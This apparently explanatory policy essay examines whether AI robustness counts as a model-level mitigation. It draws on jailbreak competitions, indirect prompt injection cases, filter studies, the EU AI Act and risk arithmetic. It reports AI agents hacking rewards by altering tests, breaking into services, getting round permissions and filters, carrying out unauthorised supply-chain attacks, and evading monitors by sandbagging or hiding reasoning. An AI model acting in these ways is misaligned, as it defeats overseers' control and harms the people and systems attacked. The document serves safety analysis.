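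Agents give attackers another route, because they read emails, web pages and code that outsiders have written. An attacker can hide instructions in this material, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Extreme harm would require agents with more dangerous access. For instance, a hijacked programming agent might add a hidden flaw to software that many hospitals and power companies use, which would let the attacker into all of them at once.

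A model can also exploit errors in the system that scores it. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model usually does the scoring, and it makes mistakes. Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because of those mistakes. The effect is much like an attack on the scorer, although nobody planned one. An agent rewarded for making software pass its tests might learn to change the tests.

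OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a higher score, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyberattack skills. Such cheating could become far more dangerous if companies let AI do their safety research. An agent that had learned to produce convincing results instead of correct ones might persuade its developers that an unsafe successor was safe.

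### The right skills and the wrong goal

The remaining route is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The standard example is the coin experiment described earlier, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They used the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the training levels.

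The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it but still skilfully avoided obstacles. More training on the original levels would not have helped, because the two goals had identical losses there.

When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it less often. This amounted to adding the right distributions to U in the second objective. But they could do this only because they knew that the coin's position might matter. Frontier models learn from a huge variety of tasks, and nobody can list all the goals that are consistent with their rewards.

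The CoinRun agent stayed competent when the coin moved, which made its failure worse than if it had become confused, run into a wall and stopped. Similarly, a model that behaves well throughout training might have learned to behave well in general, or only when somebody could check. Tests under supervision would give the same results in both cases. CoinRun does not show that frontier models have learned to behave well only when somebody could check, but it does show that good behaviour in training cannot rule this out.

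### Does robustness come with size?

Larger models do better on most tests of ability, so they might be expected to resist attacks better too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two families of open-weight models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The researchers trained most of the models to do simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam, and then ran automated attacks. An attack succeeded if the model classified an example correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. All the results are for the models alone, without filters.

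Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When the Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

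Adversarial training was much more reliable. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary examples. After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The training also took little computing power. In one test on the spam task, it cut the success rate of an attack of fixed strength from 50% to under 10%, using 0.001% of the computing power used for pretraining.

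Adversarial training protected the models against attacks in or near the set Δ, but not reliably against distant ones. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. When the researchers changed the attack slightly, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones kept less. No model of any size reliably resisted an attack well outside those used in training.

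Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing power attackers and defenders needed. If a developer doubled the computing power for adversarial training, an attacker needed more to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. Suppose the attacker needed only twice as much each time the developer used four times as much. A developer who used 100 times as much computing power would then force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

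Attackers had this advantage at every model size in the study. It shrank as the models grew, so very large models might eventually take fewer resources to defend than to attack. That would help frontier developers, but the prediction is an extrapolation from simple tasks and models much smaller than today's best.

### Refusals by the model alone

Safety training, like any other training, works best on inputs similar to the examples it used. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University put 520 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English but to 53% in Zulu. Zulu is a low-resource language, meaning models have relatively little text in it to learn from. The researchers used OpenAI's own service, so the figures include the effect of any checks OpenAI applied there.

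GPT-4 is out of date, so the Zulu figure is a poor guide to current models, but it shows how large a gap an ordinary distribution shift can cause. Developers can close this kind of gap because they know which languages exist and can add examples in them, but they cannot add examples of situations they have not thought of.

Recent tests of refusals cover tasks as well as questions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of 61 malicious programming requests, such as requests to write malware, and ran each ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It also refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks that involved using a computer. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so Anthropic also tested 61 permitted requests about computer security, and Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of them.

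These refusal rates are almost the same as those of the earlier Mythos 5. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, refused fewer of the programming requests (83.6%) but more of the computer tasks (93.8%). In a separate set of tests, Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has released, so these results fit the finding that capability alone does not make a model robust.

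OpenAI has reported a much larger improvement. On its own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques. If so, the model itself has become more robust. But OpenAI chose both the training and the test, so it may have trained the model against attacks similar to those in the test. The results of Howe and colleagues suggest that robustness to very different attacks could be much lower.

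### Agents that read hostile text

The largest public test of agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security, offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and used simulated tools in 44 scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Every model broke its rules repeatedly. In one scenario, an attacker got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

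Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. For forbidden actions, such as unauthorised use of a tool, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5 was more capable than GPT-4o and about ten times its size, but it was not proportionally more robust.

The organisers also tried some of the most effective attacks on other models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries, and attacks that worked against the most robust models tended to work against the others too. One successful attack could therefore compromise agents from several companies at once, which matters more for extreme harm than the average success rate does.

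In a second competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, all by hiding text in material the agents would read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues counted 8,648 successes (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final message.

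The two competitions are weak evidence of any change in agents' robustness. The overall attack success rate was 12.7% in the first and about 3.2% in the second, but the first figure counts sessions, which could include many attempts, and the second counts attempts. Per attempt, the first competition's rate was about 3.4%. The second competition also set attackers a harder task, because they had to conceal what they had done. Neither competition's success rates separate the robustness of the models from the effect of any filters their developers were running.

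Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single hidden message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas real attackers usually have to guess. However, successes rose in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

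Gray Swan has since compiled 1,804 attacks from its competitions into a benchmark with 37 scenarios. The 2026 system card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran with their standard filters but without those designed to catch hidden instructions. When a standard filter was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the task. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, so its score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. The effect on the score was probably small, because attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs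 that Opus 4.8 took over and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

These numbers are much better than those from the competitions, but the test was easier in that the attacks came from a fixed list, and Gray Swan had not designed them for the models in the table. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones.

Robustness also varies greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 78.6% after about eight, so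 some tasks must have been easy to attack while others resisted nearly every attempt.

### What filters add

With safeguards on, attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts. Filters have done better against dangerous questions. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study Anthropic's researchers published in early 2025, tested filters that check both what a user asks and what the model answers. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% worked against the model alone and 4.4% worked when the filters were added. The filters increased computing use by about 24% and slightly raised the share of harmless requests that were blocked.

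Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. Within days, four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. So a filter that stops more than 95% of a set of automated attacks may still fail against a few determined people.

In 2026 a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Like the earlier figure, this one measures how well the filter handles one known attack and is not evidence of how well it would block a new one.

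The time or money an attacker needs is a better measure for this purpose, because it includes the search for new attacks. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but finding them now takes more effort. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another that came out six months later. The resulting jailbreaks worked on 98% and 89% of requests, respectively. A novice would probably need far longer than seven hours. These figures are for the model and its filters together, and the institute attributes much of the increase in effort to extra layers of protection that several companies had added.

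The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and much less time on other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the gains to targeted investment by companies, not to more capable models. Malicious cyber requests have been harder to guard against, perhaps because many legitimate requests look similar. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was acting as an agent.

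The figure of seven hours of expert work may also overstate the protection if attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four systems with their safeguards on. Finding a jailbreak that was universal in every area cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,000. An expert who learned from each failure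 could probably find one for less, and even $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much robustness figures for a model can differ from those for the full product. On OpenAI's cyber tests the model refused only 59% of jailbreak requests, yet with its filters on it was one of the two strongest systems in FAR.AI's comparison. The tests used different attacks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the filters contribute. But a reader would greatly underestimate the product from the model's refusal rate alone, or overestimate the model from the product's ranking alone.

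Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos. A robustness figure for Fable therefore does not apply to Mythos unless the test excluded those safeguards.

For open-weight models, only the figures for the model without filters are relevant, because users can switch the filters off. Even those figures may stop applying, since removing the trained refusals takes few resources. The UK AI Security Institute has seen much less progress in protecting these models. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further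 training could undo it.

### Unfamiliar settings and the model as adversary

Far fewer measurements exist of how frontier models behave in new settings when nobody is attacking them, although loss of control depends mostly on this. The available results for GPT-6 Astra point in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

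Both results can be correct, because a model can improve on its developer's usual tasks and get worse in a setting the developer did not train for. A distribution shift would produce this pattern. Nobody knows which simulation better resembles the situations Astra will encounter next year.

The institute has also seen such behaviour outside a simulation. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found that the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In those cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

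Monitoring is meant to catch these cases, but the possible adversary is the model itself, and models become more capable with each generation. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI has mostly seen this behavior when it instructed the model to hide, and in its other tests Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing side tasks undetected, which it treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

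## Does robustness belong among model-level mitigations?

A model-level mitigation changes how the trained model itself behaves, so robustness training, which makes a model harder to trick, seems like an obvious example. If regulators count it as one, a developer can cite its model's robustness as a reason to release the model or to use fewer filters. Otherwise, the developer has to control the risk another way and has less reason to pay for robustness.

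### How researchers classify it

Ziosi and colleagues list robustness as a model-level mitigation, alongside fine-tuning and unlearning (training a model to lose a dangerous ability). They use "robustness" to cover safety failures under both distribution shift and attack.

The survey by Uuk and colleagues covers robustness more narrowly. One of its 27 measures is "adversarial robustness", the use of methods such as adversarial training to protect models against jailbreaks and other attacks, but none deals with unfamiliar situations in which nobody is attacking. At most 7% of the experts thought adversarial robustness infeasible, but it was not among the eight priority measures, which did include filtering of inputs and outputs. In their comments, experts generally called it good practice but not enough by itself. Some warned that a model might learn to resist only the kinds of attack used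 in its training, or might become less useful for harmless tasks.

In their 2024 *Science* article, Bengio and colleagues list robustness among the research problems that need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI. Their proposals for governments rely on other measures, such as licensing, access controls and limits on the autonomy of AI systems in important roles. This classification mainly reflects how well they judge the methods to work today, so robustness could still count as a mitigation once the methods improve. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) deal with immature methods more simply, by including them in their catalogue with the label "experimental".

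Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, classify safety work by how it lowers risk:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, such as the chemicals in a factory. The owner can use less dangerous chemicals (reducing the hazard), build the factory far from a town (reducing exposure), or give the workers protective clothing (reducing vulnerability). In AI, alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Protective clothing is a mitigation even though it doesn't make the chemicals less toxic. On this view, robustness is also a mitigation, though it doesn't reduce the hazard itself.

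### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or help decide university admissions, to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that come from their surroundings. The Act calls this robustness. It uses "cybersecurity" for a separate requirement that these systems resist outsiders who try to manipulate them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that distribution shift falls mainly under the legal term "robustness" and adversarial inputs mainly under "cybersecurity".

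For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 covers robustness only against attacks. Developers must test these models against attackers and give them adequate cybersecurity. The Act's explanatory text mentions the circumvention of safety measures, which would include jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit duty to make the models cope with distribution shift. As of May 2025, the Act was therefore stricter on this point for a bank's loan-scoring system than for a frontier model. A company that builds a loan-scoring system on a frontier model is responsible for making the system robust, even though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

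The omission may result from difficult negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models. It may also matter less than it seems, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks in general, which would presumably include a loss of control that began in an unfamiliar situation.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes robustness a quality that other safeguards must have. Companies that sign it agree to use safety mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning to remove safeguards, given how they release the model. Trained refusals and filters both have to meet this condition. Yoshua Bengio, first author of the *Science* article, also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code. The article and the Code are compatible,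 because a regulator can require safeguards to withstand attack while researchers are still working out how to achieve this. Like Article 55, this part of the Code covers attacks but does not mention unfamiliar situations.

### Protection built into the product

Safety engineers generally prefer protection that is part of the product. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, designers should first make the product itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions last. The designer of a paper shredder, for example, would first make the slot too narrow for a finger, then add a switch that stops the motor when someone opens the lid, and finally print a warning on the machine. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the order is based on the assumption that built-in protection will probably keep working, while guards can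 fail, people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions.

They apply this order to AI, ranking mitigations by how close they are to the source of the danger. Changes to the training data come first, followed by changes to the model, safeguards around the model, and measures that help the rest of society protect itself. This ranking favours a robust model over a fragile one behind a filter. Trained behaviour stays with the model wherever it runs, but an employee may have access that bypasses the filter, or a thief may copy the weights without the filter.

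But the analogy overstates the safety of trained refusals. The narrow slot removes the danger, whereas a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon still contains the knowledge. Trained refusal is more like a sensor that stops a shredder's blades when it detects a finger. The sensor comes with the machine, but it can fail, and the blades are still there. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closer to the narrow slot. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that this can reliably prevent models from learning complex scientific subjects, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as abusive language. That is encouraging for extreme risks, since making a biological weapon depends on complex science.

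In open-weight models, robustness to clever prompts helps only against people who don't modify the model. Users can switch off the filters, which leaves only the protection in the model and seems to strengthen the case for counting robustness as a model-level mitigation. But they can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and attackers can often recover abilities that unlearning was supposed to remove. A better protection would survive fine-tuning. Gipiškis and colleagues list one candidate, training a model so that modifying it for malicious purposes becomes too expensive while ordinary modifications stay easy, but they label this method experimental.

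The other argument for including robustness concerns loss of control. Filters and monitors work best on dangers their designers foresaw, but a loss of control might begin in a situation nobody foresaw, such as an agent finding a working password for the system that monitors it. If the monitors don't detect the danger, the outcome depends on how the model behaves. Good behaviour in such situations would be extremely valuable, but a developer would also have to know that its model would behave well in them.

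### A quality or a measure?

Because robustness is a quality of a model's behaviour, a critic might object that it cannot be a mitigation at all. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk management measure as one designed to lower risk, alone or in combination with others. Fitting a fire-resistant door is a measure in this sense, but fire resistance itself is only a quality of the door. Similarly, a company that lists "robustness" among its mitigations has named the result it wants but not what it did to achieve it.

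This is correct, but companies can easily fix it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for assessing AI applications, gives the example of an image classifier that had to tell ships from other objects. An analysis showed that it was relying on the pattern of the waves rather than the ship, so the developers retrained it on images with more varied waves. The retraining was the measure, and the classifier's performance on unfamiliar water would show how well it had worked.

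An AI company could likewise list adversarial training as the mitigation and report robustness as evidence of its effect. This would also make it obvious if a company had tested robustness without changing the model.

### Robustness and bad goals

A more serious objection is that robustness could make a model with bad goals more dangerous. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was robust in one sense, because it still avoided obstacles skilfully. An agent with a harmful goal is much less dangerous if it gives up whenever a server is down or a password has changed than if it looks for another way in.

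This kind of persistence is not robustness if robustness means that a model keeps behaving *acceptably*. Training should count as a mitigation only if it makes acceptable behaviour more reliable. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar distinction by assigning robustness to vulnerability and alignment to hazard. The multiplication sign in their formula for risk is only shorthand for how the factors interact, but as a rough illustration, if training halves a model's vulnerability to manipulation and makes it three times as good at carrying out a harmful plan, the risk rises by half.

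Training a model to ignore people who try to talk it out of its instructions might also teach it to ignore an operator with a good reason to stop it. Developers cannot always separate these effects. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, because it failed to meet the company's bar for safety. A company that wants credit for robustness training should therefore have to show that the model still accepts correction afterwards.

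### Situations nobody can test

Companies can hire people to attack a model, but they cannot collect examples of situations that have never occurred. Poretschkin and colleagues avoid claiming too much by having developers define the range of inputs that an application should process correctly. Robustness then means coping with small disturbances within that range, such as image noise or typing errors. The application only has to detect inputs outside the range. For example, a ship classifier should recognise a ship in light fog, but given an X-ray, it should report that it cannot classify the image.

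Such a boundary is much harder to draw for a frontier model, which people use for almost anything. Detectors can fail too, because a situation that is new to the model may also be new to the detector. But developers can limit what an agent is able to do by specifying which accounts, tools and networks it may use and having other software block everything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions it needs for its task. Developers don't have to predict why an agent might try to exceed its permissions, but the limits have to hold, and OpenAI's agents got around theirs through an internal package service.

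For now, nobody has a good basis for counting robustness to extreme shifts as a mitigation. Research on it could still be very valuable. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that no real system can be completely reliable, but they point out that if catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, cutting that rate to a tenth makes the average wait for one ten times as long. Training on more varied situations probably helps systems handle some new ones, though nobody can say which.

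### When layers fail together

Counting robustness as a model-level mitigation could also create false confidence, especially when a company combines it with other safeguards. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component of a system separately and then combine the results. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the failure rates, but the resulting estimate can be badly wrong.

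Suppose a model and a filter each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the filter also misses 1% of the attacks that get past the model, so only 0.01% of all attacks succeed. If the filter misses exactly the same attacks as the model, 1% still succeed and the filter adds nothing. The filter's added protection depends on what share of the attacks that beat the model also beat the filter.

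| Share of attacks beating the model that also beat the filter | Successes per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 1 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 100% (identical failures) | 100 |

Engineers sometimes count reliability in nines. A safeguard that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Layering two safeguards that have two nines each gives the system four nines if they fail independently, but only two if they always fail together.

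Layers of defense can share a weakness. A company might build its filter from a version of the model it protects, or train both on data that contains very little Zulu. Both could fail at once on inputs that are extremely different from anything in their training data.

Failures can be correlated even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of attacks come from experts who beat each layer half the time, while everyone else's attacks beat each layer 0.5% of the time. Each layer then misses about 1% of attacks. For any given attacker, beating the model does not make it easier to beat the filter. Yet about 0.25% of attacks get past both layers, 25 times the rate you would get by multiplying the two failure rates. About 99% of the successful attacks come from the experts, who are probably also most able to do something dangerous with the answers.

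Robustness still belongs on the list, because the filter alone would let through 1% of attacks. But companies should test their safeguards together, for example by taking attacks that beat the model and trying them on the filter. In the test of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, about one in twenty of the computer-generated jailbreaks that beat the model also beat the filters. This is a useful measure of the overlap, but only for attacks of that kind, since the person who later found a universal jailbreak could beat both layers almost at will.

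### Four different cases

Whether robustness should count depends on the kind of failure and on how the company releases the model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Count it as one layer, if it has held up against new attacks | Count only what survives fine-tuning |
| Extreme shifts | Do not count it yet; restrict what the model can do | Do not count it; release only if the model lacks the dangerous ability |

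Robustness to attack is most useful in a closed model, because it slows attackers down and the developer can use that time to respond. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of working, and the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts. An attacker then has an 18% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If better training reduces the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker's overall chance falls to 2%. Attackers can open new accounts, but that takes effort and gives the developer more chances to notice them. The developer can also retrain the model when somebody finds a new attack.

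With an open-weight model, no one can stop an attacker by closing their account. Someone who makes 5,000 attempts on their own computer is almost certain to succeed if each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and still has a 99% chance of success if that figure falls to 0.1%. The training improvement that helped so much with the closed model therefore makes hardly any difference against a patient attacker, even one who never fine-tunes the model. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so a model that resisted some requests completely would do better. But the developer could not fix any weakness that people found later, because it cannot recall the copies.

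For extreme shifts, the developer of a closed model can also limit an agent's permissions, monitor it and shut it down. These safeguards may fail in an unfamiliar situation too, but the developer can at least test whether shutdown works. The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that somebody will connect it to tools and systems the developer never considered, without monitoring it. The only good basis for releasing such a model is evidence that it could not cause extreme harm even if it behaved badly.

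### What partial evidence should change

Companies will almost always have incomplete evidence of a model's robustness when they decide whether to release it. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because such evidence can mislead the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable. They note that red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, depends heavily on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures that appear after release.

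The company should claim no more than its tests support. If 3,000 attacks on the complete two-layer system all fail, it can conclude only that similar attacks succeed less than about 0.1% of the time, as with the 3,000 clean tests described earlier. Supporting the 0.01% figure that comes from multiplying the two layers' failure rates would take about 30,000 attacks without a success. If the acceptable limit is 0.05%, the company has not yet shown that it meets the limit and should run more tests or add another safeguard. It should also leave a safety margin for attackers who are more skilled than its testers.

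Failed tests often deserve much more weight than passed ones, especially when a model may behave differently under supervision. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden harmful goal. Of these, 90 pass a supervised test because they usually behave well when watched. Of the 900 harmless models, 891 pass. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a model has a harmful goal only from 10% to about 9%, while failing raises it to about 53%.

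If the model passes, the company should therefore change almost nothing about the release, and it certainly should not remove a safeguard on the strength of the pass. If the model fails, the company should stop the release until somebody has found the cause. It should not reject the model permanently for failing, because nearly half of the models that fail are harmless.

Evidence can also affect how a company releases a model, not only whether it does. For example, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor on OpenAI's programming tasks but carried out more supply-chain attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Averaging these results would hide the difference between them. A company with this evidence could let the model work on ordinary programming tasks but require a person's approval before it publishes software that other people will install.

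Such evidence applies only to the system that the company tested. If the company later gives the model a new tool, extends its tasks from an hour to a week or lets customers fine-tune it, the earlier results may no longer apply, even if the model's weights have not changed. The company should repeat the relevant tests and keep the old limits in place until it has the results.
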